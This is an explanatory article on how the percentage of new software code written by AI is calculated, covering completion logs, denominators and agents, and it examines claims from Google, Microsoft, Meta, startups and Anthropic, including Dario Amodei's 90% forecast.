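# The share of new software code written by AI: how it is measured and what has been claimed

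## What is counted, and the first figures from code editors

The AI share of code is the amount of new software code attributed to AI, divided by all the new code counted, for a stated unit, place and period. Companies have published such percentages since AI coding assistants reached the market in the early 2020s, and the figures have risen quickly. Google's rose from about a quarter in late 2024 to 75% in April 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a share above 80% in May 2026. The methods for calculating these percentages differ greatly. In one case, Google's engineers correctly reported both 29% and 71% for the same feature over the same four weeks.

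Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, which also holds the history of every change. A commit is one recorded set of changes. On most teams, a programmer opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before adding it to the main code. Code that they accept into the shared repository is called merged code.

AI enters this process mainly through code completion and coding agents. Code completion is a feature of the editor, the program in which people write code. It suggests the next words or lines as the programmer types, and the programmer presses a key to accept them or keeps typing. A coding agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, then edits files, runs the code and prepares a whole change, which may span many files. The first published percentages all came from code completion, as did the usual ways of counting.

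### The ratio and the choices behind it

Every figure of this kind has the same form:

AI share of code = new code attributed to AI ÷ all new code counted

Anyone who computes the share of new code written by AI has to decide what unit to use, what counts as written by AI, what the denominator includes, and at what stage and over what scope to count.

AI's share of new code has been measured in characters, lines, functions and pull requests. A one-line fix and a thousand-line module each count as one pull request, so a count of pull requests (GitHub published some in 2026) can't be compared with a count of characters. The choice of unit affects the result even within one set of logs. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, cites a study of more than 400 developers at ZoomInfo, who accepted 33% of the suggestions they saw but only 20% of the suggested lines.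 Presumably they rejected long suggestions more often than short ones.

Attribution is the rule or software that decides which code counts as AI's, for example when a programmer accepts ten suggested lines and rewrites four of them, or copies a function from a chatbot. There is no standard method. *The Golden Metrics*, written by Nick on behalf of Codeium, a vendor of coding assistants, explains that the company traced each character of newly committed code back to see whether it came from an accepted suggestion. Under that rule, text from conventional autocomplete, which long predates language models, counts as human-written.

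The denominator may include everything that entered the files or only what people typed by hand, and it may cover the whole workforce or only those who use the tool. The choice of denominator gets the least attention, yet in Google's case it more than doubled the result.

Counts also differ in when they are taken and what they cover. A count can be taken as code appears in the editor, when the change is merged, or months later, when some of the code has already been removed. It can cover one team, one company's main repository, or all of a product's paying customers. Codeium counted code when it was committed, while Google and Meta, in the logs described below, counted it as it was entered in the editor.

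### How an editor log becomes a percentage

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts a large part of the world's repositories, has published the fullest description of the raw data. Its completion tool, GitHub Copilot, went into limited preview in June 2021. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) lists the events that the tool logs for each user.

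The process starts with an "opportunity", a moment when a suggestion might fit, for example because the cursor is not in the middle of a word. The editor sends the surrounding code to the model. If the answer comes back before the programmer has moved on, and passes some filters, the editor displays the suggestion and logs it as shown. If the programmer accepts it, the editor logs the acceptance and the number of characters. The software then checks after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds whether the text is still there, either untouched or "mostly unchanged", meaning that less than a third of it differs by edit distance.

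Ziegler and colleagues studied 2,047 users over four weeks in early 2022. The average user had about 13,100 opportunities, saw 1,870 suggestions and accepted 504 of them, an acceptance rate of 27%. The accepted text came to about 25,900 characters per user, or about 53 characters per accepted suggestion, which is roughly a line of code.

Users often edit or delete suggestions after accepting them. In GitHub's log, on average 64% of a user's accepted suggestions were unchanged after 30 seconds, and 46% after ten minutes. Including lightly edited suggestions, the figures were 86% and 76%, so many of the changes in those ten minutes were minor. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports a similar gap for a tool that completes scripts in the automation language Ansible. Users initially accepted 65.9% of suggestions, but the rate fell to 49.1% when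 the researchers excluded those that users had then deleted or edited by half or more. A share of code calculated from accepted characters includes all the text that users later removed, unless someone subtracts it, and GitHub's log has no data beyond ten minutes after acceptance.

Calculating AI's share of code from accepted suggestions also requires a record of the code that did not come from AI. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta did this for CodeCompose, its internal completion tool. Meta added up the length of every accepted suggestion and compared it with the characters that developers typed, leaving out large copy-pastes and refactors (reorganisations of existing code). Across 16,000 developers, 4.5 million suggestions and nine programming languages, the acceptance rate was 22% and the AI share of typed characters was 8%.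 The log doesn't record which code reached the codebase or stayed there, so it can't support the paper's claim that CodeCompose produces "a substantial portion of the codebase".

### GitHub Copilot's early percentages

The first widely reported figures came from GitHub. In October 2021, Axios' *GitHub sees uptick in coders using AI assistant* (2021) attributed 30% of newly written code to Copilot, but the editors later corrected the story and headline because the figure applied only to some programming languages. When Copilot went on general sale in June 2022, GitHub (2022) said it was writing nearly 40% of code "in files where it's enabled", for popular languages such as Python. According to CIO Dive, Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, told investors the same month that the company's telemetry showed Copilot writing up to 35% to 40% of the code in such files.

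The average across all languages was lower. GitHub's product page *Your AI pair programmer*, archived in December 2022, puts the average at "more than 27%" of developers' code files and the figure for certain languages like Python at 40%. It also gives an acceptance rate of 26%.

The figure people remember came in February 2023, when GitHub (2023) announced that Copilot was behind an average of 46% of a developer's code across all languages, compared with 27% in June 2022. In Java, the figure was 61%. The company attributed the increase to a better model. However, its wording was inconsistent. The announcement compares 27% of "code files" with 46% of "code". In a companion post the same day, GitHub wrote that Copilot had generated 27% of developers' code and that 46% of code was "being built using" it. A chart description in that post gives the figure as "up to 46% of all code" instead of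 an average.

None of these pages contains a formula, so it is unclear whether the unit was characters or lines, whether pasted text counted, or what happened to suggestions that users accepted and then deleted. The scope is somewhat clearer. The figures cover people who used Copilot and, in the 2022 statements, the files in which they had it switched on. They are not estimates of the AI share of all code on GitHub or of all code written anywhere.

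Acceptance rates, meanwhile, hardly changed. In *Sea Change in Software Development*, Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023) found that 934,533 Copilot users accepted nearly 30% of suggestions on average. The least active fifth of developers, whom the paper treats as the least experienced, accepted 31.9%, and the most active fifth accepted 26.2%.

### Why a 30% acceptance rate and a 46% share can both be true

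An acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. It is not a share of code, because the number shown includes ignored suggestions, which never become code.

Take a programmer who sees 100 suggestions and accepts 30, at the 53 characters apiece that Ziegler and colleagues measured. That makes 1,590 characters from AI. If the programmer types another 1,870 characters by hand, the AI share is 46%. If the programmer types 15,000 by hand, the share is just under 10%, with the same acceptance rate. In symbols, with *S* suggestions shown, acceptance rate *a*, average accepted length *L* and *H* other characters in the denominator:

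AI share = (*S* × *a* × *L*) ÷ (*S* × *a* × *L* + *H*)

The acceptance rate is one of four quantities that determine the share of new code written by AI, and the other three can outweigh it. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022), which gives Google's first published log figures, reports that single-line suggestions had an acceptance rate of 25% and made up 2.6% of new code. Multi-line suggestions had a higher acceptance rate, 34%, and were more than three times as long when accepted. Yet they made up only 0.6% of new code, probably because they appeared far less often and to fewer developers.

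At Meta, by contrast, Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) found in *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* that multi-line suggestions made up 16% of the suggestions displayed but 42% of the characters accepted.

The same arithmetic can be used to check GitHub's jump from 27% to 46%. If both figures are shares of characters, AI went from producing 0.37 characters for every character from other sources to producing 0.85, an increase by a factor of 2.3. A rise in the acceptance rate from 27% to 30% would account for a factor of 1.1. The rest must come from longer suggestions, more frequent suggestions, less typing by hand, a different mix of users, or a change in the counting, but GitHub's posts don't include enough detail to tell which.

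A company can also raise its acceptance rate without AI writing any more code. Ziegler and colleagues described one way in 2022. Cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other turns one acceptance into two. Nick accuses Codeium's competitors of similar tricks, such as showing fewer suggestions. He was selling a rival product, but GitHub has since conceded part of his point. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, a post from October 2025, explains that the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, and that focusing heavily on this could favour "a high volume of simple and short suggestions". The team now also tracks the characters that users accept and keep.

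### Google's logs and their two denominators

Google is the best case to work through because its engineers published their definitions along with their results. In *AI in software engineering at Google*, Chandra and Tabachnyk (June 2024) reported an acceptance rate of 37% and an AI share of 50% of code characters. The denominator was the sum of manually typed characters and accepted characters from AI suggestions. It excluded copy-pasted characters, according to a caption and a footnote. The 50% figure therefore meant that engineers accepted as many characters from AI suggestions as they typed, not that half the text entering Google's files came from AI.

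A later paper counts differently. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, define the "fraction of code written by ML" (ML for machine learning) as follows:

fraction written by ML = accepted AI characters ÷ (typed characters + pasted characters + accepted AI characters)

Pastes count only if they are under 1,000 characters and do not contain a whole file. Over four weeks in March 2025, this fraction was 28.7%. Removing pasted text from the denominator again raised it to 70.6%. The acceptance rate was 45%, and an accepted suggestion added 62 characters on average.

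The engineers do not give the full make-up of the code, but it can be calculated from those two percentages, assuming the numerator is the same in both. The split is about 29% AI, 12% typed and 59% pasted. Out of every 100 characters counted, 28.7 came from AI. These are 70.6% of the AI and typed characters together, so AI and typing make up 28.7 ÷ 0.706 = 40.7 characters. Typing is therefore 40.7 − 28.7 = 12.0, and pasting is the remaining 59.3. For each accepted suggestion of 62 characters, Google's programmers typed about 26 characters and pasted about 128.

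The pasted part is surprisingly large, especially since the count already excludes the largest pastes. Including them would lower the 28.7% further.

| Log | Acceptance rate | Characters per accepted suggestion | AI share of characters | Pasted text in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, July 2022, single-line (Tabachnyk and Nikolov) | 25% | 21 | 2.6% | not stated |
| Google, July 2022, multi-line (Tabachnyk and Nikolov) | 34% | 73 | 0.6% | not stated |
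| Meta, 2023 (Murali and colleagues) | 22% | not stated | 8% | large pastes left out |
| Google, June 2024 (Chandra and Tabachnyk) | 37% | not stated | 50% | none |
| Google, March 2025 (Tabachnyk and colleagues) | 45% | 62 | 28.7% | pastes under 1,000 characters, except whole files |
| Google, March 2025 (Tabachnyk and colleagues) | 45% | 62 | 70.6% | none |

Google's 50% figure for June 2024 is comparable with the later 70.6%, and the two show a large rise in AI's share in well under a year. The 28.7% figure for March 2025 uses a different formula, so comparing it with the 50% would wrongly suggest that the share fell by almost half. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has quoted percentages in public since late 2024, but they may not follow either formula.

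Which denominator is better depends on the question. The 70.6% figure, which excludes pasted text, is the better measure of how much of the new code composed at the cursor a model writes, since much pasted text is presumably existing code that a programmer moves or duplicates. It is hard to defend as a measure of where the text in the files came from, because it leaves out more than half of that text.

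But the 28.7% could be too low, because some pasted text may be AI output copied from a chat window, which Google's formula would count only in the denominator. GitHub's current metrics have a similar gap, because they count a click on Copilot's copy button as an acceptance but don't count copying the same code with the keyboard shortcut. If every pasted character in Google's count had come from a chatbot, the AI share for March 2025 would have been 88%. That is not a credible estimate, but the published figures don't rule out a share well above 28.7%.

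### What the log misses once agents write the code

All of these counts rely on a person seeing a suggestion and accepting it, a step that agents skip. Tabachnyk and colleagues place their completion figures in an early stage, where AI helps an engineer with parts of a task. They treat agents as a later stage, which their data does not cover.

Agents quickly overtook completion at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. In March 2025, 2.5 times as many users relied on completion as on agents, but by April 2026 agent users outnumbered completion users two to one, according to company data in InfoQ (2026).

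A completion log does not count code that an agent writes directly into the files. Suppose a programmer accepts 700 characters of completions and types 300, while an agent writes another 9,000. The AI share calculated from the log is still 70%, but the AI share of all the code written is 97%. As people hand more work to agents, the completion figure covers less of the code, and changes in it may be a poor guide to changes in the overall AI share.

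GitHub has had to rebuild its measurements because agents do not follow what *Lines of Code metrics*, a page of its documentation for corporate customers, calls a "suggest then accept" flow. In a sample record on that page, 345 agent edits added 2,342 lines and deleted 947, with zero lines suggested and zero acceptances, so the acceptance rate would be zero divided by zero. GitHub therefore counts agents' lines as added but not as suggested.

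The new counts have gaps too. Users with older versions of the editor or the plug-in contribute no line counts. Copilot's command-line version, which runs outside any editor, always reported zero suggested lines until a fix in July 2026, and GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026) adds that newer versions of it no longer count the same edit twice. A more important gap for measuring the AI share of code is that these totals cover only lines that came through Copilot. A customer can see how many lines the tool added in 28 days but not how many lines people typed themselves, and calculating the share requires both.

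## What Google, Microsoft, Meta and startups have claimed

Google's engineers published formulas with their percentages, but its executives gave no formula for their much better-known figures, which they announced in earnings calls and at a sales conference.

### Google's figures from 2024 to 2026

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, made the first of these claims on 29 October 2024. In his prepared remarks on the quarter's results, Pichai (2024) told investors that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code at Google", and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. *The Pulse #113*, from the programmers' newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, found the mention of review more interesting than the figure, because it implied that no AI code at Google reached users without human review.

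Pichai gave the next figure on 24 April 2025, in answer to an analyst's question. According to the transcript of Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), he recalled his earlier number as "25% of code that's checked in involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions", and said it was now "well over 30%". Checked-in code is code that engineers have committed to the company's repository.

On 29 October 2025, in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), an analyst asked where the company could still save money. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, cited "nearly half of all code generated by AI" as one example of rising productivity. Her wording changed in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* on 4 February 2026, when she said that "about 50% of our codes are written by agents, coding agents" and that Google's engineers reviewed the result.

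Pichai gave his best-known figure on 22 April 2026, in a statement for Google's Cloud Next conference. IT Brief UK quotes him as saying that "75% of all new code at Google" was "now AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. On stage he said "nearly 75%".

Google seems not to have given a new share since its April figure of 75%. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) gave investors an example of faster work instead. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) still used the April figure on 21 October. A day later, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reported Pichai's view that the percentage was no longer relevant and that Google now follows productivity and quality. There is a reasonable case for that view, since a share of 75% can't rise much further however much the tools improve.

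### Do Google's figures measure one thing?

Pichai's April 2025 answer is the closest he came to a definition, but it is ambiguous. Code that "involves" accepted suggestions could mean the accepted characters themselves, or every change that contains at least one suggestion. *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025), from the trade publication CRN, gave a third reading, reporting that more than 30 percent of employees were accepting AI-suggested code. The first reading is the most likely. Google's engineers were accepting 45% of the suggestions they saw in March 2025, so a count of changes with at least one suggestion would probably have been far above 30%.

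There is also an apparent contradiction in the dates. Google's engineers published an AI share of 50% in June 2024, four months *before* Pichai's "more than a quarter". Nobody at Google has to have been wrong, because the engineers' figure left pasted text out of the denominator. In the March 2025 logs, pasted text made up about 59% of all the characters counted. If that proportion was about the same in June 2024, the engineers' 50% converts as follows:

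50% × (1 − 0.593) ≈ 20%

With pastes counted, the engineers' figures are about 20% for June 2024 and 28.7% for March 2025. Pichai's "more than a quarter" from October 2024 falls between the two, and his "well over 30%" from April 2025 is above the second. Judging by these numbers, his early figures probably included pasted text, though other explanations could contribute. For instance, Pichai spoke of checked-in code, and engineers delete some of the suggestions they accept before checking code in.

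The later figures of 50% and 75% can't be explained only by completion replacing typing. In March 2025 Google's programmers typed about 12% of characters by hand. Even if completion had replaced all of that typing, the AI share would have reached only 41% with pasted characters in the denominator. For the share to go higher, either people pasted much less, Google changed the denominator, or Google began counting code written by agents.

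Agents are the most likely of the three, though it is unclear when they began to contribute. Taken literally, Ashkenazi's two statements mean that all AI tools together wrote nearly half the code in October 2025 and that agents alone wrote half by February 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Pichai's description of Google in April as "now shifting to truly agentic workflows". In February, Ashkenazi may have been citing the same figure for all AI tools and calling them agents.

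The rise is credible, since a company that moves from code completion to agents should expect a steep increase. The size of each step is much less certain. Changing the denominator moved the March 2025 result by 42 percentage points, more than the whole increase from "nearly half" to 75%. Without a published formula, readers can't rule out a change of that kind.

### The share of code and the speed of work

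On Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025, Pichai estimated that AI had increased the speed of Google's engineers by about 10%. His latest figure for the AI share of new code was then "well over 30%". He called speed the more important measure and said it was hard to get right. The two figures are compatible because engineers spend much of their time on design, review, testing and meetings, and an accepted suggestion may save only the few seconds it would have taken to type.

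Google's more recent evidence on speed comes from single projects. When it announced the 75% figure, it also cited a complex code migration that agents and engineers finished six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) called such comparisons "pretty impossible to fact-check". In July, Pichai offered a forecast as his example, saying that a team working on the Chrome browser was "on track" to compress two years of work into three months. These cases are weak evidence about the average project because migration and refactoring involve large numbers of similar edits, which suits agents well.

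404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes Google staff circulating jokes about how poorly the company's AI writes code and how it makes their jobs harder. Memes are weak evidence about a workforce of that size, and they don't contradict the 75% figure, because a tool can write most of the code and still leave people with tedious corrections. Pichai has conceded part of the complaint. *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he accepted that Google needs to improve at coding. The Decoder, citing Business Insider, reports that some employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, may use Claude Code, a coding agent from its competitor Anthropic.

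### Nadella and Zuckerberg at LlamaCon

Microsoft's figure comes from its chief executive, Satya Nadella. On 29 April 2025, Mark Zuckerberg asked him on stage how much of Microsoft's code AI was writing. They were at LlamaCon, a developer conference held by Zuckerberg's company, Meta. APH Networks' *Microsoft CEO claims 30% of its new code is written by AI*, a repost of a PCWorld article, has the longest version of the answer. Nadella first said that the use of AI agents to review code had increased. He then estimated that "maybe 20, 30 percent of the code that is inside of our repos today", followed by a phrase about "some of our projects", was "probably all written by software".

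Outlets transcribed the middle phrase of Nadella's sentence differently, which changes its meaning. The Verge's *Up to 30 percent of some Microsoft code is now written* has "in some of our projects", which limits the estimate to an unnamed set of projects. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's CEO reveals that AI writes up to 30% of its code* has "and some of our projects", and concludes that AI may have written certain projects in full. The APH Networks version has "and in". Nadella was speaking off the cuff, and the sentence is grammatically awkward in every version.

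He also spoke of code "inside of our repos", but his figure is more plausible as a share of new code, perhaps in the projects that had taken up the tools. Taken literally, the phrase covers everything Microsoft stores, including decades of work on Windows and Office. For AI to account for 25% of that code, it would need to have added one line for every three that people wrote, which is very unlikely.

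The headlines dropped most of Nadella's qualifications. SiliconANGLE's *Satya Nadella says AI is now writing 30% of Microsoft’s code* (2025) used the top of his range, left out the "maybe", and in its text applied the estimate to all the code in the company's repositories. Benzinga's *Satya Nadella Says AI Now Writes 30% Of Microsoft's Code* did much the same, and Tom's Hardware rounded up to a third. The Verge kept "some" in its headline and noted that it was unclear how Microsoft was measuring or how much code was involved. The change to Google's first figure was milder. McKenna (2024) dropped the word "new" from the headline, *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*, but kept it in the article.

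Nadella added that AI did very well in Python and less well in C++, according to *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (Crouse, 2025) and other reports. A company-wide percentage therefore depends partly on which languages the company uses. Microsoft's older products contain a lot of C++, which a young web company may not use at all.

When Nadella asked him the same question, Zuckerberg had no comparable number for Meta, according to GeekWire, but he predicted that AI would do perhaps half of the development within about a year. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had predicted on the podcast 20VC that AI would generate 95% of all code within five years, or by about 2030. Scott expected people to keep deciding what to build, which he considered the more interesting part of authorship.

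By 2026 Meta had internal targets, but they used a different measure from Google's. One was for 65% of engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If every engineer commits the same amount of code, Meta could meet this target with an AI share anywhere from about 49% to about 91%, though Semafor summarised Meta as aiming for "similar levels" to Google's 75% by the middle of the year. The share would be about 49% if 65% of engineers only just passed the threshold and the rest used no AI, and about 91% if those 65% used AI for everything and the rest stopped just short of the threshold. The target also counts code that engineers produced *using* AI, which may include lines they wrote themselves.

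### Startups, Coinbase and Robinhood

The highest early claim came from Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in startups in batches. In March 2025 Jared Friedman, a managing partner, said in a video discussion that a quarter of the companies in the Winter 2025 batch had codebases about 95% written by AI. The partners had asked founders for estimates, and Friedman said the figure compared code typed by people with code from AI, excluding lines that import existing libraries. He stressed that these founders were skilled programmers who could have built the products themselves.

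The claim says nothing about the other three quarters of the batch, and a founder's estimate is not a log. Still, 95% is believable for a company a few months old, because of how a codebase accumulates. If *O* is the amount of old code, *N* the amount of new code and *f* the AI share of the new code, then, assuming that people wrote all the old code and nobody deletes any of it:

AI share of the codebase = (*f* × *N*) ÷ (*O* + *N*)

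A startup has no old code, so AI's share of its codebase equals *f*, the AI share of new code. If an established company with 100 million lines of human-written code adds 10 million lines in a year, and AI writes 95% of them, AI's share of the codebase at the end of that year is only 8.6%.

A new company probably also has a higher *f*. It can choose languages that the models handle well, and its code is small enough for an agent to read most of it at once. It has few internal conventions to follow and no customers whose systems an error could break. An engineer at Google or Microsoft more often makes a small change to a large system that depends on in-house tools, which appear less in the models' training data.

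Two financial technology companies claimed shares between these extremes. Vlad Tenev, chief executive of the brokerage Robinhood, said on 20VC in July 2025 that AI was writing about half of the company's new code. He added that it had become hard to tell which code people had written, which also makes his estimate hard to check. In September 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, posted that AI generated about 40% of the code written there each day and that he wanted more than 50% by October. He said that people must review and understand the code and that some parts of the business could not use it. At Snap, which runs Snapchat, the AI-written share of new code reached 65% in April 2026, according to Semafor.

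| Speaker or company | Date | Claim | Scope | Basis given for the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai, Google | October 2024 | more than 25% | new code | none |
| Friedman, Y Combinator | March 2025 | about 95% at a quarter of companies | whole codebases, Winter 2025 batch | founders' estimates, without library imports |
| Pichai, Google | April 2025 | well over 30% | checked-in code | accepted suggestions, no formula |
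| Nadella, Microsoft | April 2025 | maybe 20% to 30% | code in repositories, perhaps only some projects | none |
| Tenev, Robinhood | July 2025 | about 50% | new code | none |
| Armstrong, Coinbase | September 2025 | about 40% | code written daily | none |
| Ashkenazi, Google | October 2025 | nearly half | "all code" | none |
| Ashkenazi, Google | February 2026 | about 50% | code written by agents | none |
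| Pichai, Google | April 2026 | 75% | new code | none |
| Snap | April 2026 | 65% | new code | none |

### What the speakers stand to gain

Google and Microsoft sell coding assistants, so reporting that AI writes a high share of their own code helps advertise those products. Pichai gave the 75% figure at a conference for cloud customers, alongside other examples of Google using its own AI.

Companies also make these claims to investors. When Ashkenazi said that agents write half of Google's code, she was answering a question about how Alphabet would find savings while spending $175 billion to $185 billion on infrastructure in a year. Computer Weekly took her answer to suggest that Alphabet doesn't need more software developers, although she announced further hiring in AI and cloud computing on the same call. The connection between AI-written code and staffing was more direct at Snap, which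 Semafor reported cut its planned headcount immediately after reaching 65%.

Y Combinator owns stakes in the startups it describes and gains if investors believe that a few founders with AI can do the work of a large team. Coinbase and Robinhood don't sell coding tools, but their chief executives also benefit from looking efficient and modern.

None of this makes the numbers false. Listed companies face legal risk if they mislead investors on an earnings call, which discourages them from making up figures but does much less to stop them from choosing the most flattering of several defensible counts. Targets such as Armstrong's and Meta's also give engineers a reason to use AI for code they could have written as quickly by hand, which raises the measured share even if the work goes no faster.

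## The prediction that AI would write 90% of code, and Anthropic's own count

The best-known claim about AI's share of code is a forecast that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in answer to a question about jobs. The transcript is in the Council's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. "I think we'll be there in three to six months", he said of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He was more tentative about the longer term, saying that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" in which AI writes "essentially all of the code".

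He added that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as people did those parts, though he thought AI would eventually take over those parts too. The 90% therefore referred to the share of code AI would write, not the share of programmers who would lose their jobs.

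Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all code produced anywhere. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed the next day and expected a share of 20% to 30%.

### What Anthropic's staff said afterwards

In September 2025, as the six months were ending, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, a range too wide to show whether the prediction of 90% had come true.

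Amodei was firmer in October. At a Salesforce conference, he told the company's chief executive, Marc Benioff, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. This qualification got less attention than the claim, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* applied the figure to the whole company in its headline and to "most teams" in its text.

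The claims went higher in January 2026. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who put the share of code written by AI across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%". Cherny had not written any code himself for more than two months. A company spokesperson gave a lower range of 70% to 90% and said that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code.

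Patel raised the subject again in an early 2026 podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said that the 90% had "happened, at least at some places", including Anthropic, but he now called it "a very weak criterion". He described much harder ones: AI writes all the lines, then does 90% of engineers' whole job (including testing and writing memos), then does all of that job as it exists today. He expected demand for software engineers to fall by 90% only after that.

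### Greenblatt's check

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the "absolutely true" claim in October 2025. Greenblatt concluded that AI was writing about 50% of the lines merged across Anthropic, and around 90% on a minority of teams. If the count included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts run once and thrown away, he thought the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

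Greenblatt made these estimates as a well-informed outsider. He had no log to publish, and he relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, which readers can't check. He also rejected an employee's public claim of 90%, made at a conference.

His rules for counting were fairly generous to Amodei. He left out code that models produce during their own training, and probably one-off scripts. But he counted code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, such as a quick web page for viewing experimental results, as long as an employee might have written that kind of thing. Even so, he expected a reasonable version of the prediction to come true in 9 to 15 months instead of 3 to 6. He also asked Anthropic to publish a figure and say exactly what it covered.

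### Anthropic's count of merged lines

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out as a research preview in February 2025, so by this count Claude was writing a few percent of merged lines when Amodei made his prediction a few weeks later. The early figure may be too low, because employees were then copying snippets from a chatbot into their editors, and attribution software may not detect copied text.

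Greenblatt's estimate fits this series. October 2025 is about halfway between the two dates, and 50% is a little over halfway between the two shares.

According to a footnote, the figure covers lines merged to production, meaning code that goes into the company's working systems, and is conservative for two reasons. The attribution software misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not attributed to Claude include auto-generated code, which nobody typed by hand either. Conventional programs have long produced such code, for example from a description of a data format.

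The second reason could matter a good deal. Suppose that 80 of every 100 merged lines are Claude's and that 11 are auto-generated. Leaving out the auto-generated lines gives:

80 ÷ (100 − 11) ≈ 90%

Anthropic doesn't say how many lines are auto-generated, so this example only illustrates how few such lines could account for the difference between 80% and 90%.

The same footnote explains why the company's leaders have said 90% or more. Their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, most of which never reaches production. People are probably more willing to let Claude write such code, since a mistake in a throwaway script does little harm. Both figures can be right because they cover different code.

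Anthropic's count is better defined than Google's 75%, but the company hasn't published its attribution rule.

### Was the prediction right?

Whether the prediction came true depends on which code Amodei meant. The six-month deadline fell in September 2025 and the twelve-month one in March 2026. He said only that "we may be" in such a world after twelve months, so the second column shows whether that possibility came about.

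| Reading | 90% within six months? | Essentially all within twelve months? |
|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | No | No, at least for code that people keep |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | No, about 50% in October 2025 | No, still only somewhere above 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic's best teams | Roughly, around 90% in October 2025 | For some engineers, but about 90% for Claude Code in January 2026 |
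| All code at Anthropic, including scripts | Perhaps, closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025 | Unclear, leaders estimated 90% or more |

The first reading fits his words best. He was discussing the effect of AI on jobs in general, and he named no company. His phrase "what we are finding" somewhat supports a narrower reading, but he only later began to defend the prediction with figures from Anthropic.

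On that reading, the prediction failed at six months. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* compared it with the 25% to 30% that Google and Microsoft had reported. The Information asked Claude, which gave the prediction an F and estimated, from industry surveys, that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence, but the estimate is far below 90%. In the same column, Rahul Sonwalkar, founder of the startup Julius AI, said he could believe 90% for the visible parts of websites and apps if the count included code that AI had only drafted. He thought the share was much lower for the systems behind them.

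At twelve months there was more disagreement. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), the blogger John Gruber wrote that AI might well be generating 90% or more of the lines written that day. He had no data, but he could be right if the count includes every line an agent produces, even those people discard within the hour. For code that companies keep, "essentially all" is very hard to believe. Even Google put the AI-written share of its new code at only about half in February 2026, and estimates for the wider industry were lower.

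Amodei was wrong about the date but much closer on the direction. A rise from a few percent to more than 80% in 15 months is very fast, and Krishna's figure of 20% to 30% is now far too low for Anthropic and Google. Greenblatt's forecast of 9 to 15 months, which ran until June 2026, was about right if Anthropic's count excludes auto-generated lines and slightly too optimistic if it includes them.

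### From a share to an amount of code

A share doesn't show how much code there is. Let *s* be the AI share, and let *h* be the number of lines that people now write, divided by the number they wrote before AI. If people wrote everything before, the total compared with the old total is:

growth in code = *h* ÷ (1 − *s*)

If AI's share is 90% and people write as much code as ever (*h* = 1), the total is ten times what it was. If the share is 90% but AI only replaces typing, people write a tenth of what they used to (*h* = 0.1) and the total doesn't change.

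Gruber suggests that something close to the first case may be happening, with people writing about as many lines as a year earlier and AI adding programs that nobody would have written otherwise. The first case may also explain Amodei's claim in October 2025, reported by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, that AI had made Anthropic's teams roughly ten times as productive. The formula gives ten for a 90% share, but only if people type as much as before and every line is worth the same.

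Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. A reader of Redwood Research's post objected that this would require a sharp drop in the quality of merged code, and expected at least a fourfold gain. But the share can also reach 90% with no drop in quality if AI types what people would have typed anyway. The amount of code then stays the same, and the gain is limited to the time saved on typing.

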